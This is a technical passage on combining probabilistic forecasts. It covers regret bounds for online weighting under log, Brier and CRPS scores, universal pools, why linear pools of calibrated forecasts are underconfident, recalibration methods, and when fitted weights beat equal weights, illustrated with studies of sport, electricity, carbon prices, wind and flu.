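A forecasts better in the first two periods and reaches 89% of the weight, but it does badly in the third and falls to 47.1%. The pool's probabilities multiply to 0.051, halfway between A's 0.048 and B's 0.054. The total log scores are −2.976 for the pool, −3.037 for A and −2.919 for B. The regret is 0.057, well below the limit of log 2 = 0.693. An equal division of trust has zero relative entropy to the starting weights, so the pool must score at least the members' average of −2.978, which it slightly exceeds.

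### Exp-concavity

The argument works because the exponential of the log score is the density itself, which is linear in the forecast. Other scores need only a weaker version of this property. A scoring rule is exp-concave with constant η if, for every outcome y, exp(η S(P, y)) is a concave function of the forecast P. The forecaster still uses a linear pool but updates the weights by

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(η S(Pᵢ, y)).

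By the definition of exp-concavity, the exponential of η times the pool's score is at least the weighted average of the members' exponentials. That average is the factor by which the total unscaled weight changes. Multiplying over all the outcomes, as before, gives

regret against the best member ≤ (log K)/η.

Exp-concavity is stronger than concavity. Let φ(t) be the score along the straight line between two forecasts, as in the earlier test. Concavity requires φ″ ≤ 0, whereas exp-concavity requires

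φ″ ≤ −η (φ′)².

The score's downward curvature, −φ″, must therefore be at least η(φ′)². For the log score, φ″ = −(φ′)², so the largest η that works is 1. For the squared error of a yes/no forecast, −(p − y)², a change of δ in p gives φ″ = −2δ² and (φ′)² = 4(p − y)²δ². The error p − y can be as large as 1, so the largest η that always works is 1/2.

The constant for the CRPS follows from the one for squared error. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Integral Mixability*, prove that if several scores share a constant η, their average has it too. For exp-concavity, this follows because the square of an average slope is at most the average of the squared slopes. On an interval of length R, the CRPS is R times the average squared error over the thresholds. Multiplying a score by R divides its constant by R, so η is 1/(2R) and the regret is at most 2R log K.

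No constant larger than 1/(2R) works for the CRPS on an interval of length R. Suppose one member is certain of the bottom of the interval, another is certain of the top, and the top occurs. With weight t on the second member, the pool's score is φ(t) = −R(1 − t)². At t = 0, φ″ is −2R and (φ′)² is 4R², so the condition φ″ + η(φ′)² ≤ 0 requires η ≤ 1/(2R). On an unbounded range, R can be as large as we like, so no positive η works, although the CRPS is still concave there.

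The limit comes from the size of the possible losses. For any kernel score, the same calculation gives η = 1/(2M), where M is the largest possible loss. A kernel score with bounded losses, such as one with a bell-shaped kernel, therefore has a positive constant even when the outcomes are unbounded.

With ten members, the CRPS and temperatures that stay within a 50-degree range, total regret is guaranteed to be at most 230 degrees, or an average of 0.23 degrees per day over 1,000 days. The log score's guarantee doesn't depend on the range.

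### When the score is only concave

If a score is concave but not exp-concave, the pool still scores at least the weighted average of its members' scores. Suppose the scores on any outcome lie within a range of length M. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then implies that the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(ηSᵢ) is at most η times the weighted average score plus η²M²/8. Adding up over T outcomes,

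regret ≤ (log K)/η + ηTM²/8.

Increasing η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the η that minimizes their sum gives a bound of M√(T log K / 2). With ten members, 1,000 yes/no events and squared error, the bound is 33.9, compared with 4.6 from exp-concavity. The regret per forecast still shrinks to zero, but at the rate 1/√T instead of 1/T.

Some scores have regret of this size. Suppose two members predict 0 and 1, the outcomes are fair coin flips, and the score is minus the absolute error of a weighted average of the two predictions. Every weighted average has an expected loss of ½ per flip. The luckier member's expected lead over any such average is about 12.6 after 1,000 flips and four times as much after 16,000. Under squared error, a steady prediction of ½ loses ¼ per flip, far less than either member.

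Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at the median, so the problem affects forecasters who combine quantiles. Berrisch and Ziel (2021), in *CRPS Learning*, avoid the problem by making assumptions about the outcomes. They show that the second derivative of the expected pinball loss is the density of the outcome at the forecast quantile. If that density never falls below some positive level over the range of possible outcomes, the expected loss has enough curvature for the regret per forecast to shrink almost as fast as 1/T. Because of these assumptions, the guarantee no longer covers every sequence of outcomes.

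### Better constants from a different rule

The proof for exp-concave scores requires a single forecast whose exponentiated score, exp(ηS), is at least the weighted average of the members' exponentiated scores under every outcome. If the score S is exp-concave with constant η, the linear pool is such a forecast. A score is mixable with constant η if such a forecast exists for any member forecasts and weights, even if it isn't the linear pool.

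For the squared error of a yes/no event, the constant rises from 1/2 to 2 with the rule

p = ½ − ¼ log[ ∑ wᵢ exp(−2pᵢ²) / ∑ wᵢ exp(−2(1 − pᵢ)²) ].

The rule combines equally weighted forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 into 0.330, compared with the linear pool's 0.3. V'yugin and Trunov (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, apply it to the members' cumulative probabilities at every threshold and prove that the resulting bound on excess CRPS is a quarter of the linear pool's.

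| Score | η, linear pool | Largest regret | η, best rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | log K | 1 | log K |
| Squared error, yes/no event | 1/2 | 2 log K | 2 | ½ log K |
| Brier, summed over categories | 1/4 | 4 log K | 1 | log K |
| CRPS, range of length R | 1/(2R) | 2R log K | 2/R | ½R log K |

In *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) prove the Brier score's entry for the best rule, for any number of categories. They also show that no method can guarantee a regret below log K. They test the rule on bookmakers' odds, converted to probabilities, for 6,473 English football matches (eight bookmakers) and 10,087 tennis matches (four). The table shows the furthest each method ever fell behind the bookmaker with the best total Brier score at the time.

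| Method | Football | Guarantee | Tennis | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule, η = 1 | 1.156 | 2.079 | 1.202 | 1.386 |
| Linear pool, cautious η | 1.662 | 11.090 | 2.445 | 5.545 |
| Linear pool, η = 1 | 1.128 | none | 1.109 | none |
| Bayes' rule | 1.060 | none | 4.653 | none |
| Always follow the current leader | 2.798 | none | 1.560 | none |
| Equal weights | 2.542 | none | 3.793 | none |

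Minimising the guaranteed bound on the linear pool's loss gives a cautious η of 3/16 for football and 1/4 for tennis. The linear pool did better with η = 1, which is too high for any guarantee of this kind, so the theoretical gap between the two rules mostly concerns sequences that don't occur in sport. Bayes' rule, which updates the weights by the log score, was the best method on football and the worst on tennis, because its guarantee doesn't carry over to the Brier score.

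V'yugin and Trunov tested both rules on forecasts of hourly electricity demand from 21 members. One member was trained on all the data, four on a single season each, and sixteen on a single time of day in a single season. Each member had a confidence level between 0 and 1, which fell to zero outside its speciality. The update treats a member with zero confidence as if it had repeated the pool's forecast, so its weight neither gains nor loses relative to the pool. Using the confidence levels improved the total CRPS, and the nonlinear rule was slightly better than the linear pool throughout.

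In their experiments, they also redistributed 0.1% of the total weight equally among the members after each update. This leaves a member that has done badly for years with enough weight to recover quickly if conditions change. If the redistributed share is chosen suitably, the pool's total log loss can stay within order (k + 1) log(TK) of that of a forecaster who switches between members k times.

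### Competing with the best fixed pool

All the guarantees so far compare the pool with one member or with an average of members' scores, whereas stacking is meant to find the best fixed pool, which can score much higher. In the three-period example, a constant weight of 0.558 on A would have scored −2.177, far better than either member or the updated pool. Bayes' rule cannot match such a pool in the long run, because its weights usually end up on one member.

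Thomas Cover solved the equivalent problem for investors in 1991 with the universal portfolio. Each member corresponds to a stock, and its density corresponds to the stock's growth over the day. A fixed pool is then a portfolio that the investor rebalances to the same proportions every day, and the total log score is the logarithm of the final wealth. Cover spread the money evenly over all such portfolios and moved none of it between them afterwards. For forecasters, this means treating every possible fixed pool as a member and applying Bayes' rule to them all. The result is still a linear pool of the original members, whose weights are the posterior average of the fixed pools' weights.

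| Method | Weight on A in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule on the two members | 0.500, 0.667, 0.889 | −2.976 |
| Universal pool | 0.500, 0.556, 0.646 | −2.386 |
| Best fixed pool, in hindsight | 0.558 throughout | −2.177 |

There are infinitely many fixed pools, so log K no longer limits the regret. The proof uses the fact that pools with similar weights have similar scores:

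1. Take the best fixed weights, and move a fraction α of the total to any other set of weights. The pools that can result make up a share α^(K−1) of all possible pools.
2. Each of them gives every outcome at least 1 − α times the density that the best pool gives it.
3. The universal pool's densities therefore multiply to at least α^(K−1)(1 − α)^T times the best pool's product.
4. Set α = 1/(T + 1). The factor (1 − α)^T is then at least 1/e, so the regret is at most (K − 1) log(T + 1) + 1.

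For an exp-concave score, the same steps give this bound divided by η.

The bound on how far the universal pool can fall behind the best fixed pool grows with the logarithm of T, while the gain from pooling grows in proportion to T. If some fixed pool is better than every member, the universal pool will therefore eventually beat every member too, though this can take a long time. For Geweke and Amisano's six models and 7,324 trading days, the bound is 45.5, and the best fixed pool beat the best model by 53. The universal pool is thus guaranteed to beat the best model by only about 7 points, far less than daily refitting achieved in practice.

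The average over all pools is also hard to compute with many members. The gradient trick takes less computation, replacing each member's score in the update with the derivative of the pool's score with respect to that member's weight. For the log score, this derivative is pₜᵢ/mₜ. A concave function lies below its tangents, so the regret against any fixed pool is at most the regret measured with these derivatives. If the derivatives are bounded, the regret is of order √(T log K). This bound grows faster with T than Cover's but much more slowly with K, so it suits short records with many members. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also gives a no-regret guarantee for logarithmic pools.

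### An application to carbon prices

Berrisch and Ziel tested online weights on the price of European emission allowances, which companies need in order to emit carbon dioxide. They had 2,092 daily prices from 2013 to 2020 and five models: exponential smoothing, a quantile regression and three models with changing volatility. They refitted each model on a rolling window of 250 days, which left 1,841 days for testing. Each model forecast the 99 percentiles of the next day's log price.

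The method averages the members' quantiles, so it isn't a linear pool, and it can give a member different weights at different percentiles. It combines the gradient trick with Bernstein online aggregation, which gives each member its own learning rate and lowers that rate as the member's performance relative to the pool becomes more variable. The table shows the improvement in average CRPS over equal weights, multiplied by 10,000, and the p-value from a test of whether the method is better than equal weights.

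| Method | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.037 | 0.41 |
| Bernstein, one weight per member | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Bernstein, separate weights at each percentile | 0.170 | 0.055 |
| Bernstein, weights smoothed across percentiles | 0.182 | 0.039 |
| Exponential weights with the gradient trick, smoothed | 0.107 | 0.12 |
| Approximate Bayesian model averaging, smoothed | −0.040 | 0.80 |
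| Unconstrained refit on the last 30 days, smoothed | −3.495 | above 0.999 |

The smoothed Bernstein weights scored best of the 28 combination methods in the study, so a p-value of 0.039 is weak evidence that they beat equal weights. The evidence against refitting the weights on a short window without constraints is much stronger. The best single model, which allows for extreme price changes, scored better than the online methods in the first year, before their weights had settled.

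Forecasters who expect the best weights to drift can also discount old scores. In a simulation with drifting weights, this raised the average CRPS of the smoothed method from −0.2953 to −0.2930. But discounting at a constant rate gives up the long-run guarantees, because the weights keep responding to chance differences in recent scores. *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2023) extends the method to the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices, with weights that vary by hour as well as by percentile, and reports a significant improvement over equal weights.

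## Checking the pooled forecast for calibration and overfitting

With a concave score, the search for weights finds the pool that scores best on the fitting data. Its forecasts may still be too spread out, or its weights may partly reflect chance patterns in that data, in which case the pool will score worse on new outcomes.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose an outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part and another knows the second. Both are calibrated if each forecasts a normal distribution centred on the part they know, with a variance of 2 from the two parts they don't know.

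A draw from the pool comes from member i with probability wᵢ. If member i's forecast has mean mᵢ and variance σᵢ², and m is the pool's mean, the pool's variance is

∑ wᵢσᵢ² + ∑ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first term is the members' average variance, and the second is their disagreement under squared error. With equal weights, the disagreement in the example averages 0.5, so the pool's variance averages 2.5. But the pool's mean is a better forecast than either member's. Its error is half of each known part plus all of the third, so its squared error averages ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

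| Forecast | Average variance of the forecast | Average squared error of its mean | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part known | 3 | 3 | −1.968 |
| One member | 2 | 2 | −1.766 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.687 |
| Average of the members' quantiles | 2 | 1.5 | −1.641 |
| Normal with the pool's mean and the right variance | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.622 |
| Both parts known | 1 | 1 | −1.419 |

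The two members are interchangeable, so equal weights are optimal under every concave score. The best linear pool scores better than either member but is still underconfident, because its variance is too large by 1, twice the disagreement.

Krüger proves this for every kernel score. Disagreement among the members raises the pool's entropy above their average entropy and lowers its loss below their average loss by the same amount. If each member's average loss equals its average entropy, the pool's average loss is therefore lower than its average entropy by twice the average disagreement. Under the CRPS, quantile averages are also underconfident, though no more uncertain than the linear pool.

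Changing the weights can't fix the problem. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove this in *Combining Predictive Distributions* using each forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, F(y). For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The pool's value is the weighted average of the members' values, which varies less than they do unless they are perfectly correlated, so the pool's variance is below 1/12 whenever differing members share the weight. Hora (2004) showed that a pool of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) extended the result to yes/no events. The 2011 proof covers any number of members and shows that the pool is always too spread out.

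Suppose two forecasters of a yes/no event start from even odds, and each receives an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. When both forecast 80%, the linear pool is also 80%, but the event happens 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time.

These results assume that the member forecasts are calibrated. Real forecasts are often overconfident, and then the extra spread from pooling helps. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains why linear pools do well in practice. But if every member is too spread out, no linear pool of them can be calibrated.

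### The histogram check

The proof also suggests a check:

1. Take outcomes that played no part in fitting the weights.
2. Record the pool's cumulative probability at each outcome.
3. Count how many of these values fall into each tenth of the range from 0 to 1.

A calibrated forecast gives a roughly flat histogram. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in their tails, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. In the three-part example, the pool's values have a variance of 0.062 instead of the 0.083 of a calibrated forecast, and each outer tenth holds about 5% of outcomes. The pool's central 90% interval contains the outcome about 96% of the time.

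The hump takes a fairly long record to detect. Among 100 outcomes, the two outer tenths together would hold about 11 instead of 20, a shortfall of a little over two standard errors. For yes/no events, the equivalent check is to group similar forecasts and compare each group's average probability with how often the event happened.

A forecast can have a flat histogram without being good. In the table, the forecast that uses neither part has a flat histogram but the worst score.

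These histograms need a single number as the outcome. Krüger also compares a pool's average score with its average entropy, which works for outcomes of any kind. Over 550 trading days, his pools of exchange-rate forecasts were significantly underconfident for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, whether the weights were equal, fitted or varying from day to day. In about 100 quarterly forecasts of US inflation, he found no significant miscalibration.

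### Recalibrating the pool

The beta-transformed pool, which Gneiting and Ranjan study, passes the linear pool's cumulative probability through the cumulative distribution of a beta distribution:

F(x) = B_α,β(∑ wᵢFᵢ(x)).

Setting α = β = 1 gives the linear pool. When α and β are equal and above 1, the transformation narrows the forecast. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that, for yes/no events, it raises probabilities above one half and lowers those below. With α = β = 3, it turns 80% into 94.2% and leaves 50% unchanged. This almost exactly corrects the pool of two forecasters with independent signals. In the three-part example, setting both parameters to about 1.5 gives roughly the right spread.

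With the log score, the transformation preserves part of the concavity. The score at the outcome is

log ∑ wᵢpᵢ(y) + log b(∑ wᵢFᵢ(y)),

where b is the beta density. If α and β are fixed at 1 or more, both terms are concave functions of something linear in the weights, so the score is concave in the weights. For fixed weights, it is also concave in α and β. But it isn't concave in all of them together, so a search that fits everything at once may stop at a local optimum. Starting from the fitted linear pool with α = β = 1 guarantees a result at least as good as that pool on the fitting data.

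Krüger (2012) points out in *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools* that the averaging inequality no longer holds after the beta transformation. If two members both give an event a probability of 20%, the transformation with α = β = 3 lowers the pooled probability to 5.8%. If the event happens, the pool's log score is −2.85, while each member's is −1.61.

Under the Brier score, even the concavity in the weights fails. Suppose the members forecast 0 and 0.4, the event happens and α = β = 3. The transformed forecast scores −1 with all the weight on the first member and −0.466 with all the weight on the second, an average of −0.733. With equal weights it scores −0.888, but concavity would require at least −0.733. The CRPS adds up Brier scores, so it is no longer quadratic in the weights either. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble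 forecasts* (2016) fits α, β and the weight by minimising the average CRPS numerically.

Another correction, the Gaussian pool, comes from Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*. They forecast the date of the first hard freeze in Norway and nearby regions by combining a seasonal forecast of about 50 simulations with a shorter-range one of 11. Their method converts each forecast's cumulative probability to the matching point on a standard normal distribution, gᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ), and averages these points. It then subtracts a shift μ, divides by a spread σ and converts the result back to a probability. In the three-part example, μ = 0 and σ = 0.866 give the calibrated normal distribution in the fifth row of the table.

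The Gaussian pool also suits the log score. In terms of aᵢ = wᵢ/σ and c = μ/σ, its score is

−½(∑ aᵢgᵢ − c)² + log ∑ aᵢgᵢ′ + a constant,

where gᵢ′ is the slope of gᵢ at the outcome. Both terms are concave, so a single search can find the best weights, shift and spread together.

The rank-based weights of Allen and colleagues recalibrate the pool while keeping the objective quadratic. Using them amounts to a linear pool of many single-value forecasts, one for the smallest value in the first member's sample, one for its second smallest, and so on. All the results for kernel scores therefore still apply. The ordinary linear pool of the members is the special case in which all of a member's ranks get the same weight. The rank-based method has more weights to estimate, 83 instead of 3 in their test.

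The test used hourly wind speed forecasts up to 33 hours ahead, from three operational models at 82 Swiss weather stations. The weights were fitted on two years of data and tested on a third year.

The gains of 10–18% over fitted linear weights and 20–30% over equal weights came largely from correcting errors in the raw forecasts. These forecasts were too narrow and strongly biased towards high winds, so the fit put large weights on each sample's lowest and highest values. When Allen and colleagues corrected each model separately before pooling, the improvement was around 10%. Most of the weight then moved to the middle ranks, which narrows the pool, as one would expect when its members are calibrated.

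### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Pools with equal weights often score better on new data than pools with fitted weights, a result that forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. *The Simulacrum* (2026) gives the usual explanation that errors in estimating the weights cancel the gain from fitting them.

The two-member formula for kernel scores shows when this happens. Let Δ be the true difference between the members' average scores, d their average divergence, v the variance of the score difference on a single outcome and n the number of past outcomes. The average score falls by d times the squared error in the weight. Treating d as known,

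- equal weights cost Δ²/(4d);
- fitted weights cost v/(4dn) on average.

Fitting therefore helps only if n is greater than v/Δ², that is, if the true difference between the members exceeds the standard error of its estimate. The divergence cancels out because it affects both losses equally.

The earlier forecasters have Brier losses of 0.20 and 0.22 and a divergence of 0.06. For yes/no events with these losses, v is roughly 0.046, so a fitted weight needs about 116 events to match the expected loss of equal weights. With 50 events, the fitted weight has a standard deviation of about 0.25 around its best value of 2/3.

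| Pool | Average loss on the 50 fitting events | Average loss on new events |
|---|---|---|
| Better member alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Equal weights | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Fitted weights | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| Best possible weights | 0.193 | 0.193 |

The fitted pool scores best on the data used to estimate its weights but worse than equal weights on new outcomes, so detecting the overfitting requires new outcomes. The table does not restrict the weight to between 0 and 1, which would reduce the overfitting a little. Overfitting gets worse with more members, since there are more weights to estimate.

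In a simulation by Krüger that falls close to the break-even point, one of three forecasters was about 12% more accurate than the others. Weights fitted to 16 outcomes did slightly worse than equal weights, with an average CRPS of −1.01 against −0.99 (higher is better). Weights fitted to 125 outcomes did slightly better, with −0.97 against −0.98.

For his inflation forecasts, he refitted the weights each quarter on the previous 16 quarters. Fitted weights had a better average energy score than equal weights for the current quarter (−1.10 against −1.19) but a worse one for a year ahead (−1.76 against −1.70). Neither difference was significant. Among the four exchange rates, fitted weights were significantly better only for the Canadian dollar.

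Fitted weights did much better on the Swiss wind forecasts, where the models differed greatly in skill and the record was long. They improved the CRPS by 10–16% over the best single model, while equal weights beat that model only at some forecast horizons. After each model was corrected, the fitted pool, the equally weighted pool and the best model scored about the same.

Small differences in score are also hard to detect. In simulations based on US economic data, Krüger (2012) found that an equally weighted pool often scored nearly as well as the true model, and that standard tests were poor at distinguishing the two even in large samples. On real US data, equally weighted pools beat every individual model in half the comparisons.

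### Shrinking the weights

Forecasters don't have to choose between the fitted weights and equal weights. With two members, moving only a fraction s of the way from equal weights to the fitted weight reduces the effect of noise but leaves some bias. If the best weight differs from ½ by δ and the fitted weight has variance V, the best fraction is

s = δ²/(δ² + V).

In the example with 50 events, δ is 1/6 and V is 0.064, so s is about 0.30. The expected loss relative to the best weights is then 0.0012, compared with 0.0017 for equal weights and 0.0039 for fully fitted weights. But δ is unknown, and estimating it brings back some of the noise.

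A prior on the weights has a similar effect. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over all possible sets of weights. With every parameter equal to λ, it is centred on equal weights and adds (λ − 1)∑ log wᵢ to the total score. When λ is at least 1, this term is concave, so a concave score still has a single peak after shrinkage towards equal weights.

Wadsworth and Niemi tested two such priors in their method, which weights each possible pool by the prior times the exponential of its total CRPS. They simulated 3,000 epidemics, each with 35 weeks of infections, and combined four models to forecast one week ahead. Each weight has a standard deviation around ¼ of 0.19 under the weaker prior (λ = 1) and 0.03 under the stronger prior (λ = 50).

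The stronger prior had the best average CRPS and log score of the five methods in most weeks. By median score, the weaker prior was one of the two best methods, which suggests that shrinkage mainly prevented occasional very bad forecasts. The stronger prior's forecasts were less well calibrated, and their histogram resembled the one for equal weights.

Their real-data test used one-week-ahead forecasts of flu hospitalisations in 53 US regions from the CDC's 2023–24 competition. The weights used the weaker prior and changed weekly. Two of the rival methods, including Bayesian model averaging, weight models by past performance. The table shows the number of regions in which each method ranked first or last by average CRPS.

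| Method | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Wadsworth and Niemi's method | 31 | 3 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 17 | 14 |
| Adaptive variable selection | 5 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 36 |

This is one of the clearest recent results against equal weights, though it covers a single season in which neighbouring regions had similar epidemics. The ranks don't show how large the differences were. The study also left out every team that had missed a week, so its pool was smaller and more regular than the one the CDC had to combine.

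### Letting the data set the amount of shrinkage

Shrinkage is needed more when the weights vary with the inputs, since the model that looks best at one input may have done well there only by chance. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* therefore estimates from the data how much the weights should vary.

For data in groups, such as states, the method makes model k's weight in group j proportional to exp(αⱼₖ). Each αⱼₖ has a normal prior with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. If every σₖ is zero, all groups share the same weights, and if every σₖ is very large, each group gets its own. The method estimates μₖ and σₖ along with the weights, so groups with little data stay close to the common values. Maximizing the posterior density would be useless, because it is infinite where every σₖ is zero. The method therefore averages over many simulated draws from the posterior.

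The first test used a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their well water. Five regression models predicted whether each household was interested in switching to a neighbour's well. Yao, Pirš and colleagues fitted the models and weights to 2,000 households and tested them on the other 1,020, repeating this for 50 random splits. They compared the hierarchical method with using one common set of weights, letting the weights vary without restriction, and selecting the best model.

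The hierarchical method had the best average log score, the smallest calibration error and the best scores on the households that each method predicted worst. Unrestricted weights had a better log score than selection but the largest calibration error. Only 7% of respondents had a high-school education, and for them the unrestricted weights were almost all 0 or 1. The unrestricted method did especially badly with small training samples.

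The second test combined eight models of the 2016 US presidential election to predict the next week's polls, with weights that varied by state and depended on the previous four weeks. The hierarchical method was best overall, followed by common weights, unrestricted weights and selection. Its lead was largest early in the year, when there were few polls, and shrank as more polls made the models alike. The hierarchical method did about as well as common weights in the states with the fewest polls and better elsewhere.

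Neither test included equal weights, so they show the value of shrinking towards common weights but do not address the forecast combination puzzle.

### Fitting with one score and reporting another

Optimal weights depend on the objective. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) notes this for forecasts of product demand. How much it matters depends on the forecasts being pooled. In the example with two uniform forecasts and an overlap of 0.01, the best weight on member 1 is 0.755 under the log score and 0.707 under the CRPS. Using the CRPS weight lowers the expected log score by 0.0055, under 1% of the gain from pooling. Using the log-score weight worsens the CRPS by 0.0044, about 3% of the gain.

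Wadsworth and Niemi found that weights fitted with the CRPS can also do well on the log score. In one simulation, the data came from two bell curves whose proportions drifted over 50 periods, and the pool combined six fixed bell curves, none of which matched either source. Their method beat equal weights and both model-averaging methods on both scores. Its lead was clearer on the log score, which it had not optimised.

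Krüger's exchange-rate forecasts gave the opposite result. He fitted the weights with the CRPS and judged the pools by both the CRPS and the squared error of their means. Fitted weights beat equal weights for three of the four currencies under the CRPS. Equal weights did better for all four under squared error, though none of these differences was significant. The members were samples of past rates over windows of one to ten years, so the CRPS may have favored windows that got the spread right, which doesn't improve the mean.

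Weights optimized for the CRPS may be zero for a poor member, even if it was the only one to give a rare outcome any probability. If that outcome occurs again, the pool's log score is minus infinity. Giving every member a small minimum weight prevents this and worsens the CRPS only slightly.
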